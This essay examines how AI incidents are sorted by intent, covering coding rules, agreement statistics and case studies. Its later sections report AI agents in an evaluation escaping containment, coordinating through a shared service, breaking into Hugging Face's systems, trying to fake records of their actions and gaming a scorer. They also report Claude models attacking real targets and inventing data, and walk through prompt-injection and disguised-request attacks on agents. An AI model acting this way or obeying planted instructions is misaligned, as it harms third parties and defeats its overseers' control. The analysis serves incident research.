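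Providers that try to filter out misuse may refuse many lawful requests. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 requests for a business letter comes from a fraudster, and that a filter catches 90% of these but wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it stops 90 of the 100 scam letters but also blocks 9,999 honest requests, about 111 for every scam letter it stops. Some of those honest requests would come from small businesses and people who write in a second language. If providers had to pay for every scam but lost little by refusing an honest customer, they would have a reason to make the filter even stricter.

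Courts and legislators have sometimes protected toolmakers for this kind of reason. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for copyright infringement by people who bought its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005, Congress shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products, with exceptions including some claims about defective guns. Neither example settles what the law on AI should be, because the first concerns copying rather than injury and the second was a political choice that many people oppose.

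The Chamber also objects that liability may discourage safety features. It argues that Tesla had to pay because it offered one innovative safety technology and the jury thought it should have included more. It quotes a Florida ruling that a manufacturer "is not an insurer for all physical injuries caused by its product". If adding a feature creates a duty to add others, a cautious company may leave the first one out. This is the Chamber's prediction, and liability could also have the opposite effect by making it expensive to sell a feature without the protections it needs.

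These objections defeat a rule that makers must pay for every foreseeable crime, but few of the laws described here go that far. The Directive requires a defect, Florida's second test requires a reasonable alternative design, and Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. A provider also needs to know only that attackers plant instructions in documents, or that people enter their weight in pounds, and doesn't have to predict which person will do it. Both are common enough to test for before release.

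Whether refusing lawful requests is justified also depends on what the refusals prevent. Blocking 111 honest letters to stop one scam is hard to justify, particularly if a bank could have held the payment. Refusing 111 students' detailed questions about nerve agents might be justified if it stops one serious attempt to make such a weapon. Makers therefore have a strong duty to plan for careless users, known methods of attack and catastrophic weapons, but a much weaker duty to plan for ordinary crimes that depend on a harmless-looking letter.

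## Can cases be sorted reliably?

Treating careless users, attackers and ordinary criminals differently only works if people can tell the cases apart. Two people who read about the same wrong drug dose should usually agree on whether someone caused it deliberately. Some researchers have tried to sort general descriptions of risks by intent, and others have sorted reports of past harm. Both groups have written workable rules, but there is much less evidence that the rules identify intent correctly.

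### Intent in the MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications. It sorts them by cause using an adapted version of Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 scheme, in which an AI system could become dangerous on purpose, by mistake, because of its environment, or independently. The adapted version separates who or what caused a risk from whether it was intended, so an AI system can also be the cause of an intentional risk. Like Yampolskiy's scheme, it also classifies risks by timing.

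| Question | Options, with the share of risks in each |
|---|---|
| **Entity:** whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| **Intent:** is the risk an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| **Timing:** does it occur before or after deployment? | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

"Other" covers risks that fit more than one option and risks whose description doesn't make clear which option applies. Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks using this scheme. Most of the rest were described in too little detail or did not fit their definition of a risk.

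The repository's definition of "intentional" is broader than malice. It would probably cover the manager who released the hospital's chatbot for the income while expecting about ten injuries. The repository codes 35% of the risks as intentional, but only 16% fall under its heading for malicious actors and misuse. The true share of malicious risks is probably somewhat higher than 16%, because attacks on AI systems come under a different heading, but the 35% figure is not an estimate of that share.

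Intent is also strongly associated with who acted. Adding up the published shares shows that about 60% of the risks attributed to humans were intentional. Of the risks attributed to AI systems, about half were unintentional and roughly a fifth were intentional.

Intent is easy to judge in some subjects. Fraud requires someone who wants to deceive. Discrimination is often unintended, because a model can pick up stereotypes from its training data, but a developer could also program a bias deliberately. Privacy cases are more mixed, and Slattery and colleagues put Samsung employees who accidentally leaked confidential material through ChatGPT under the same heading as attackers who write prompts to extract private data.

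Intent is particularly hard to assign when AI concentrates power. The cost of computing power and data may leave the best systems with a few companies even if nobody planned it. Governments may also use AI deliberately to censor and watch people. The repository puts both under one heading, so readers can infer little about intent from the heading alone.

The coding method limits what the shares can show. A single reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary. Reviewers followed the original authors' wording and tried not to infer an intention that the authors had not described. Slattery and colleagues checked whether two reviewers agreed on which documents to consider, and the reviewers agreed on 21 of 23. However, the team has not formally tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. The shares also reflect what authors write about rather than how often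 harm occurs, so a risk that many authors list appears many times even if it has never hurt anyone.

### One pathogen under two headings

Another problem is that two of the repository's headings for kinds of harm can describe the same event. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" is in the part on malicious actors and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" is in the part on system safety, but the second heading's definition includes mass harm caused by malicious people as well as by misaligned or failing systems.

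For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which 272 experts rated risks anonymously over three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. The paper needed a footnote to distinguish two of its risk categories. Harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon belongs under weapons and cyberattacks, while harm that could equally come from misuse, misalignment or an accident belongs under dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could plausibly go under both.

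On average, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if nobody adds further safeguards specific to AI. They also ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe risks. Because these two categories overlap, adding their probabilities would count some of the same biological attacks twice.

Slattery and colleagues avoided double counting in their database by placing each risk under the single most relevant heading. The count for malicious actors therefore depends on how a reviewer settles borderline cases. For example, a pathogen counts as the work of a malicious person if the reviewer places it under weapons, but placing it under dangerous capabilities leaves open whether anyone meant harm.

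### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Researchers can test a set of rules by having two people apply them separately and comparing the results. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for.

Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into misuse and failure. Each calls 60 of them misuse, and their answers compare like this:

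| | Second coder: misuse | Second coder: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: misuse** | 50 | 10 |
| **First coder: failure** | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 80 incidents. If each had instead picked 60 at random to call misuse, they would both have said misuse for about 36 incidents (0.6 × 0.6) and failure for about 16 (0.4 × 0.4). They would therefore have agreed on about 52 by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

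κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.58 counts as moderate agreement. Values above 0.6 count as substantial, and values above 0.8 as almost perfect.

The correction is especially important when deliberate harm is rare. Suppose each coder calls only 5 of the 100 incidents misuse, and only one incident is on both lists. They still agree on 92 incidents, the one they both call misuse and 91 they both call failures. But chance alone would produce agreement on about 90.5, so kappa is only about 0.16. A claim of "92% agreement" would hide how little the coders agree on which incidents are misuse.

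### Rules for coding 9,001 incidents

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) applied written rules to 9,001 AI incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 so that they could compare them with what companies disclose to investors. Of these incidents, 2,872 came from two human-curated databases and 6,129 from an OECD monitor that groups news reports.

The main coders were language models. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident from the database record and the articles it cited, and had to support each label with a quotation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 coded a tenth of the incidents separately. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison three times, which gives a range for each kappa.

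| What the coders decided | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Which type of risk occurred, out of 24 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Who provided the AI system | 0.86–0.92 |
| Who suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm first arose: in the system's behaviour, in people's use of it, or in society more widely | 0.73–0.80 |
| Who deployed the system | 0.66–0.84 |

These figures are high, particularly for the type of risk. But both models come from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes. A human coder also checked 100 incidents and agreed with Opus at a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. This is reassuring, although only one person did the check, and it covered only 100 of the 9,001 incidents.

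The models agreed less often about where the harm arose, which is the question closest to whether the system itself went wrong. The rules class a wrong output that hurts the person it concerns as a problem in the system's behaviour, and "a working system turned against someone" as a problem in its use. The models also agreed less often about who deployed the system, which bears on who could have prevented the harm. The original databases cannot be relied on for this, since one of them lists hackers who exploited Meta's support assistant as deployers alongside Meta. A high kappa for the type of risk therefore does not mean that the models agreed equally well on every question people try to settle with the word "misuse".

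Intent enters the coding through a rule called "who drove it". If a person deliberately used AI to cause harm, the incident goes under malicious actors and misuse. If the system failed or misbehaved on its own, the incident goes under misinformation or system safety. Other rules settle difficult cases:

- Deliberate harm to particular victims is fraud or targeted manipulation, while deliberate harm to public opinion is disinformation.
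- An attack on the AI system itself is a security problem, even if the attacker also obtains personal data.
- Incorrect information that misleads someone is misinformation, while an incorrect action, such as an agent deleting files, is a lack of robustness.

The second rule puts some deliberate acts outside the category for malicious actors. When Allmendinger and colleagues later combine the risk types into broader groups, they count attacks on AI systems as system failures, so the totals include these attacks in the same group as ordinary software errors. Coders could still agree perfectly on how to classify the attacks, because the rule specifies their category.

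### A separate label for misuse

The coders also answered a second question about misuse. They recorded the system's intended purpose and whether someone had used it for something else. This question is easy to confuse with the category for malicious actors, but it follows the EU AI Act, so motive is irrelevant. If they found misuse, they recorded whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible.

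Applying both sets of rules to four cases shows how the two can differ. These are illustrations, not entries in the database.

| Case | Likely type of risk | Relation to intended purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster has a general chatbot write scam letters | Malicious actors | Misuse |
| Someone uses an app built to make fake nude images to humiliate a colleague | Malicious actors | Within purpose |
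| A nurse gets a wrong dose from a writing assistant | Misinformation or overreliance | Misuse |
| A hospital's medical chatbot gives a patient a wrong dose | Misinformation | Within purpose |

The app's user means harm but uses the app exactly as its maker intended, while the nurse means no harm but uses the system in a way its maker did not intend. A table that reported only "misuse" could include either case, depending on whether misuse was defined as intending harm or as departing from the maker's intended use.

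Allmendinger and colleagues report no separate kappa for the intended-purpose label, and they don't say how many of the 9,001 incidents were labeled "misuse". The closest figure they give is for the category of malicious actors and misuse, which has 3,828 incidents, or 43%. That category is based on who drove the harm, so it excludes the nurse and includes the app's user. The kappas for other labels can't substitute for the missing one, because deciding whether a use matches the intended purpose may be harder than choosing a type of risk. Articles often don't mention what the provider meant the system to do.

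Under the rules, coders judge how someone used the system, not whether it worked. A chatbot that makes a mistake while doing its intended job is still being used as intended. Coders may answer "unclear" only if the material does not show how someone used the system. They may not copy the purpose listed in the original databases, because in misuse cases that entry often gives the aim of the person who misused the system. A coder who copied it could record fraud as the intended purpose of a general chatbot.

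The coders do not decide whether a provider could reasonably have foreseen a misuse, which the rules call "a legal question". There is also a practical reason. To decide whether a provider should have expected patients to enter their weight in pounds, a coder would need to know what the provider's tests showed, whether patients had complained and how similar products worked. A news article about one injury seldom includes all that, and the rules don't allow coders to look anywhere else. Coders who guessed might still agree with each other, because a misuse can easily seem obvious after reading about the injury.

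This restriction makes the coding more reliable but less useful for assigning responsibility, because a misuse that every provider knows about gets the same label as one that nobody could have predicted.

### Why the shares do not show a trend

A 2021 count found some malicious intent in 8 of 92 AI incidents, or about 9%, compared with the 43% in 2026. The two counts used different questions and different collections of incidents, so they do not show that the share of incidents involving deliberate harm has grown nearly fivefold.

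The choice of incidents alone can produce a change of this size. For their main analysis, Allmendinger and colleagues kept only the 1,901 incidents involving a company that had filed reports with US regulators both before and after the harm. Under the same coding rules, the share under malicious actors and misuse fell from 43% to 8%, and the share under system safety rose from 13% to 30%. Incidents with malicious actors were more likely to drop out, partly because 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents had no organisation listed as the system's provider or deployer. The 8% is close to the 2021 figure by coincidence, so the similarity is not evidence that nothing changed between the two counts.

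Decisions about what counts as one incident also affect the shares. Allmendinger and colleagues treat a continuous episode as a single incident and keep two records separate if they are unsure. In a hypothetical database of 60 system failures and 40 scams, scams make up 40% of incidents. If 31 of the scams turn out to belong to one campaign and the editors merge them, 10 scams remain and their share drops to about 14%, even though the number of victims is the same.

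The databases also depend on press coverage. As Allmendinger and colleagues point out, they miss incidents that nobody reports and include too many involving large, English-speaking companies. A fake video of a politician attracts journalists, while a patient who takes a slightly wrong dose may never learn that a chatbot was involved. More newspaper interest in deepfakes would raise the recorded share of malicious incidents even if misuse had not increased.

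Deliberate harm may still have become more common, since generative AI has made convincing fakes much cheaper to make. To measure any change, researchers would need to apply the same definition and counting rules to comparable sources for each year, and allow for changes in press coverage. Even then, they would know only what share of reported incidents was deliberate, not how likely a particular AI system is to cause deliberate harm.

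### Agreement about reports and truth about intent

Even perfect agreement between coders would not prove that they were right about intent. Suppose 15 of 100 articles wrongly blame a malicious person for a software error. Two careful coders who believe the articles will agree on all 100 incidents, so their kappa will be 1 even though 15 of their labels are wrong.

Journalists usually infer intent from what happened, what victims say or accusations in a lawsuit. The databases contain allegations as well as established facts, and Allmendinger and colleagues count a harm as reported if someone alleges it in a lawsuit or complaint. Including allegations is sensible for a database that has to cover events before courts or investigators finish their work, but it means some labels rest on one side's account.

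How coders classify a fake political video can depend on what journalists know. If journalists identify a campaign, a government or a named political group behind the fake, the coders record it as disinformation, under malicious actors. If a single fake spreads and nobody identifies who made or spread it, the coders record it as false information, a category meant for cases in which no one intended to deceive. But the maker of an anonymous fake may well have intended to deceive people. An incident could therefore move from one category to the other just because a reporter traced the video.

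Later investigations can also change the apparent cause of a failure, as happened after the 2018 Uber crash. Coders who had only the first reports, which blamed the car's vision system, could have agreed completely because those reports were clear, yet still missed most of what the federal investigation later found.

Incident records are more useful if they keep the evidence for intent next to the label. Allmendinger and colleagues publish a supporting quotation with each label, so readers can see whether the label is based on a confession, a court's finding or a reporter's guess. An incident database could also include the date of that evidence and let editors change "unclear" to "deliberate" or "accidental" when better evidence appears.

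## When a person exploits a system's failure

Better evidence about intent would settle many doubtful records, but some incidents would be hard to classify even if every fact were known, because a person meant harm and a system also failed. The fake pizza pictures that earned loyalty points are an example of such an exploited failure. A user may also disguise a harmful request, or a third party may plant instructions that someone else's agent follows. An attacker may corrupt the data a system learns from, and a crowd of users may steer a learning system into producing abuse. The three questions about intent, departure and prevention often have different answers within a single incident.

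### Disguised requests

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

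Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators lied about who they were. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences, and their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

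The operators clearly intended a crime, but it is harder to say whether Claude failed. Anthropic had trained Claude not to do what it did over the whole campaign. But Anthropic also wants Claude to help security professionals, whose work includes looking for weaknesses in networks, so the individual tasks were often ones Claude was meant to do. The conflict with Anthropic's intentions is visible only when the tasks are considered together, and the operators had arranged the work so that Claude would not consider them that way.

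Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work. This failure slowed the campaign because the operators had to check Claude's results. A record with a single box for "system failure" would not distinguish it from the failure that made the campaign possible.

Anthropic was in the best position to stop the campaign early, because it could see the requests. It could have demanded proof that these customers were testers, or looked for patterns across many tasks. In the end, Anthropic detected the operators through their sustained activity and banned their accounts over the next ten days as it found them. The targeted organisations also had a chance to stop the intrusions with their own defences. This account comes from Anthropic's own investigation, which was limited to how the group used Claude.

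Checking who gave the orders would not have helped much. Siu and colleagues point out that a user who disguises a harmful request is still authenticated and has the authority to give the agent tasks. But the user lacks permission for that particular task.

In 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by posing as the owners and asking Meta's AI support assistant to send password resets to email addresses the hackers controlled. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the takeovers began around 17 April and continued into June, and that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The hackers also defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force officer with pro-Iranian images, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

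Meta said in its breach notice that the assistant "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code, which did not check whether the email address belonged to the account. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) instead describes a malfunction in the chatbot's security logic. This is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, and its explanation is AI-generated.

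These accounts differ mainly in what they count as the system. If the system is only the part that talks to customers, it did its job by passing on a request, but if it is the whole account recovery service, it failed, because Meta meant it to send reset links only to owners. The wider definition makes more sense here because customers could not use the chat without the code behind it, and Meta had promoted the assistant as good for safety, as Koebler reports in *Meta AI product marketed as "boosting support and safety"* (2026). Meta's repair also dealt with both parts, switching off the chatbot and removing the code path that let it reset accounts.

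Meta could have prevented the takeovers by checking the address, and it may have had some warning. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. Account holders might also have protected themselves with two-factor authentication. Whittaker writes that only accounts without it were vulnerable, but the researchers Engadget cites thought accounts with it were also at risk.

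Incident databases differ on the hackers' role. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510* describes the system as "deployed by Meta, Instagram and hackers". Allmendinger and colleagues name only Meta, as both provider and deployer, because the hackers exploited a system that Meta was running. Their choice is better for assigning responsibility, because a deployer is expected to supervise and correct a system, which the hackers had neither the power nor the wish to do. A database could record the hackers in a separate field for attackers.

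Even so, Allmendinger and colleagues' labels for the incident fall on both sides of the distinction between misuse and failure. They record the harm as arising in people's interaction with the system, but in their broader grouping they count the incident as a system failure.

### Planted instructions

In prompt injection, an innocent user's agent obeys somebody else. Siu and colleagues compare this to the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which a program uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks it.

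In early 2026, an attacker exploited an AI agent used by Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant of the same name. Cline's developers had set up the agent, which was built on Claude, to sort bug reports that anyone could file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), the attacker put an instruction in the title of a report, and the agent carried it out. This eventually gave the attacker a key for publishing new versions of Cline's software.

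On 17 February the attacker used the key. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the only change in the unauthorised version was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported roughly 4,000 downloads in eight hours. One developer or automated process can download a package several times, so this is not a count of people or machines. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, which suggests that the script ran after at least some of the downloads.

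Cline had several chances to prevent this. Khan (2026), the security researcher who found the flaw, says in *Clinejection* that it was open from 21 December to 9 February and that the agent ran with broad privileges. According to the newsletter article *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Cline had known about the flaw since 1 January and did not respond to Khan, and the attacker came across his demonstration before he was ready to publish it. Anthropic could have helped by making Claude better at ignoring planted commands. The developers who installed the package could do little except delay their updates.

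The attacker's motive is unclear. The newsletter calls this person a "bug hunter", and OpenClaw is an ordinary program that people install by choice, so the aim may have been to show that the attack worked. Still, using a stolen key to change other people's software is almost certainly a crime, so the attack counts as deliberate misuse. The agent more clearly departed from its maker's intention, since Cline wanted it to sort bug reports and it followed instructions in one instead.

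Planted instructions can be harmless or malicious. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches of the public web by Google and the security company Forcepoint, which both found examples of each. These included instructions for AI agents to write like a bird, remind readers to check facts, delete files, or send money. Google found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, but neither company saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

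Some planted instructions come from companies that claim a defensive purpose. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud business sent agents prompts asking for local data and for their operating instructions. Alibaba described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop. An agent that complied would have handed over data without its user's agreement. The flaw in the agent is the same whether or not Alibaba's explanation is true, but anyone classifying the case by intent has to decide how far to believe it.

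### Corrupted training data and Tay

Attackers can also plant material earlier, in a system's training data. Lin and colleagues contrast a medical system that misreads an X-ray because of flaws in the image with one that misreads it because an attacker corrupted its training data to skew its diagnoses. Only the second is a security problem by their definitions, although the patient gets the same wrong diagnosis in both cases.

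In the second case the attacker means harm, and the training process may work as designed, learning accurately from false records. The finished model still departs from the provider's intention, which was to produce correct diagnoses. The provider could have checked the data, whoever supplied the records could have protected them, and a hospital could have had doctors review the results. Months may pass between the tampering and the first injury, so investigators may see only a system that makes mistakes. Lin and colleagues' example is hypothetical, and the warfarin result described earlier came from an experiment, so neither shows how often attackers do this in practice.

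An agent that keeps a memory is open to a similar attack after release. Siu and colleagues describe how an attacker can plant a false record that the agent later treats as if it came from someone with authority. Tests that clear the memory between tasks cannot detect this.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early example of users corrupting what a system learned. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 to study conversation. Tay imitated the casual speech of young adults and learned from the people who talked to it. Within a day it was posting racist and other offensive messages. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) reports that Microsoft deleted as many as 96,000 tweets and suspended the experiment.

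Users produced some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, while Tay composed others itself. If Microsoft had meant Tay to repeat what people typed, the repeated tweets resemble a fraudster's use of a compliant chatbot, because people abused a feature that worked. The tweets Tay composed depart more clearly from what Microsoft wanted. The incident therefore belongs in two cells of the grid. The number of deleted tweets does not show how many were of each kind, or even how many were offensive.

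Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users that "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", but did not disclose the vulnerability. Some of those users evidently wanted to cause offence, though others may only have been curious about what Tay would say. Microsoft could have blocked obvious slurs, limited what Tay learned from strangers, or had staff review its posts during the first few hours. Twitter could have suspended the account, but it had less reason than Microsoft to expect trouble.

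### Four rules applied to the Cline attack

A database that allows one label per incident needs a rule for such cases. The label could depend on the human's intent, the first cause, or the last step at which someone could have prevented the harm. The database could also allow several labels. These four options classify the Cline attack differently and direct attention to different people.

| Rule | Label for the Cline attack | Who would have to act |
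|---|---|---|
| **Follow the human's intent** | Deliberate misuse: someone published software with a stolen key | Police, and services that can identify or block the attacker |
| **Follow the first cause** | System failure: an agent with broad privileges took orders from strangers | The people who designed the agent, and perhaps Anthropic |
| **Follow the last preventable step** | Ordinary security lapse: the stolen key still worked | Whoever manages Cline's publishing keys |
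| **Give several labels** | Deliberate misuse, system failure and security lapse | All of them |

Classifying the incident by intent is the simplest rule, and it shows that there was someone to deter. But it leaves out the flaw and Cline's apparent failure to respond to Khan's warning. Anyone with a GitHub account could have attacked Cline while the flaw was open, so catching this attacker would have left the company just as exposed to the next one.

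Classifying by intent can also separate incidents that need the same repair, as with the deleted database discussed earlier. If a well-meaning programmer's bug report had misled the agent, the incident would have counted as a failure instead of misuse, but Cline would have had the same flaw to fix.

The first cause is hard to identify because each cause has earlier causes. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they are reading. Cline connected such a model to a public inbox in December and apparently left Khan's report unanswered in January, and then the attacker filed the false bug report. A coder will call this a system failure if they start from the agent's design, or misuse if they start from the first hostile act.

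Siu and colleagues narrow the choice by asking which of their four checks failed first. For Cline, it was the check on whether a command came from someone with the authority to give it. This clearly identifies the agent's failure but does not explain why people gave the agent such broad privileges. The rule can also classify similar incidents differently. In both the Cline case and the espionage campaign, an attacker talked Claude into doing something its makers did not want. But the espionage campaign began with the operators' choice of a target, so a coder would probably call it misuse.

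The last step that could have been prevented was the use of a stolen key, which has little to do with AI. By Khan's dates, the flaw was closed on 9 February but the key still worked on 17 February, so Cline could have prevented the release by cancelling the key during those eight days. This is useful to know, and Cline did later cancel the key and change how it publishes its software. But companies lose keys in many ways, and if a record mentioned only the key, another company reading it would not learn about the risk of letting an agent with broad privileges read messages from strangers.

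This rule also tends to shift blame towards victims, who are often the last people who could have prevented the harm. A developer could have waited a day before installing the new version of Cline, some Instagram users could have turned on two-factor authentication, and the organisations that the espionage group breached could have had stronger defences. Coders could limit the rule to steps that someone could reasonably have been expected to take, but they would then have to judge foresight with hindsight, and Allmendinger and colleagues' coders avoid judging foresight at all.

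### Several labels and double counting

Giving an incident several labels loses the least information about it. It also suits these attacks because one weakness often leads to another. Siu and colleagues describe a help desk agent investigating why a user called Bob cannot log in. The agent reads a forged entry identifying Bob as an administrator. It then treats the entry as true, changes its plan, gives Bob administrator powers, and stores the false fact for later sessions. Each of these four steps violates a different one of their checks, and enforcing any one of those checks would interrupt the attack.

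A single label would hide three of those opportunities. But a database that counted violations would record four violations for one attack, and totals for misuse and failure have the same problem.

Suppose a database holds 100 incidents, of which 50 are only misuse, 30 are only failures and 20 are both. A table of labels would show 70 cases of misuse and 50 of failure, which add up to 120. To recover the right number, readers have to subtract the overlap:

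incidents = misuse + failure − both = 70 + 50 − 20 = 100

They cannot do this unless the database publishes the overlap. The error is larger for financial losses if exploited failures cost more than other incidents. If each of the 20 costs $5 million and each of the other 80 costs $1 million, the true total is $180 million. The losses are $150 million under the misuse label and $130 million under the failure label. Adding them gives $280 million, which overstates the true total by more than half.

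It is better to report shared incidents as a category of their own than to split each one equally between its labels. The table then shows 50 cases of misuse alone, 30 of failure alone and 20 exploited failures, which add up to 100. An equal split also adds up to 100, with 60 for misuse and 40 for failure, but it implies that the attacker and the flaw contributed equally, which nobody has measured. Adding a third label, such as the security lapse at Cline, makes seven combinations possible, so a published table may have to merge some of them.

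Allowing several labels also makes it easier for coders to become inconsistent. Nearly every successful attack depends on some weakness, so a generous coder could add "system failure" to almost all of them, and the label would stop distinguishing anything. The appendix to Allmendinger and colleagues' work on company filings has a small example. It marks Meta's words about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" as a lack of robustness in a filing from January 2026, but as both a lack of robustness and a security vulnerability in a filing from April. If coders did this with incidents, the count for security would rise even though the incidents themselves had not changed.

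Coders can limit the drift by adding the label "system failure" only when they can name what the system did and what its maker wanted instead. The Cline attack qualifies because the agent was supposed to sort bug reports but followed instructions in one of them. A scam letter written by a chatbot does not qualify if the chatbot's maker allows persuasive letters, however much harm the letter does.

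For most purposes, it is best to keep one record per incident, label each step separately, and assign the whole incident a single category for the statistics. The record for Cline would list the attacker's false bug report, the agent's compliance with it, and the key that still worked, along with who could have prevented each. The incident would count once in a yearly total, as an exploited failure.

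## When an AI agent does harm that no one asked for

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that lets developers share AI models and data online. Nobody had told the agents to do this. They used other people's login details, took private data and experimented with faking the record of their own actions. The break-in looks like a crime, but no person wanted it, whereas when someone exploits a failure, there is an attacker whom police could arrest. A scheme based on human intent would therefore group the break-in with software errors.

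### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent in its test, ExploitGym, had to use a specified weakness in a target program to retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

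Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no model had ever solved, and the agents working on these had a strong reason to look for another way to pass.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they all installed software through one shared service. Some found that they could leave messages for one another there, and agents later used a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet. They found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these details and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on its live servers and download four private code repositories.

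OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

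The agents had already worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI did not run such a check. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

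OpenAI says instead that the agents were looking for solutions online. The two accounts overlap. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 cited information about the scorer as a reason and 89 cited solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues judged the scorer to be the main reason for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30, but they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to classify the reasoning and did not have time to check the results in detail.

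The containment failed more than once. In May, an OpenAI team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity crashed the shared service on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company closed the route they had used and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found another route within days. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

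### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were looking for a flag on a fictional company's network, and Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. However, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left the machines connected to the internet, so the models could reach real systems without breaking out of the test environment.

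The three models behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and in all four it continued.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the setting was a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
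- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it accepts that the line between them is not sharp. This view is most convincing for the research model, which acted on a false belief and stopped when the belief changed, and less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the runs that continued did so because Opus 4.7 thought the real system was part of the exercise, but its detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four. Anthropic also concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to to publish its package were less than ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

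### Where the schemes would put these events

The placements below follow from each scheme's definitions. The people who devised the schemes did not make them.

| Scheme | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent and departure**, the grid used earlier | No one meant harm, and the system departed from what its maker intended | No one meant harm, but the departure is clear only where a model went on after recognising a real target |
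| **Shah and colleagues** | Misalignment | A mistake by the research model, misalignment by Opus 4.7, and a disputable case for Mythos 5 |
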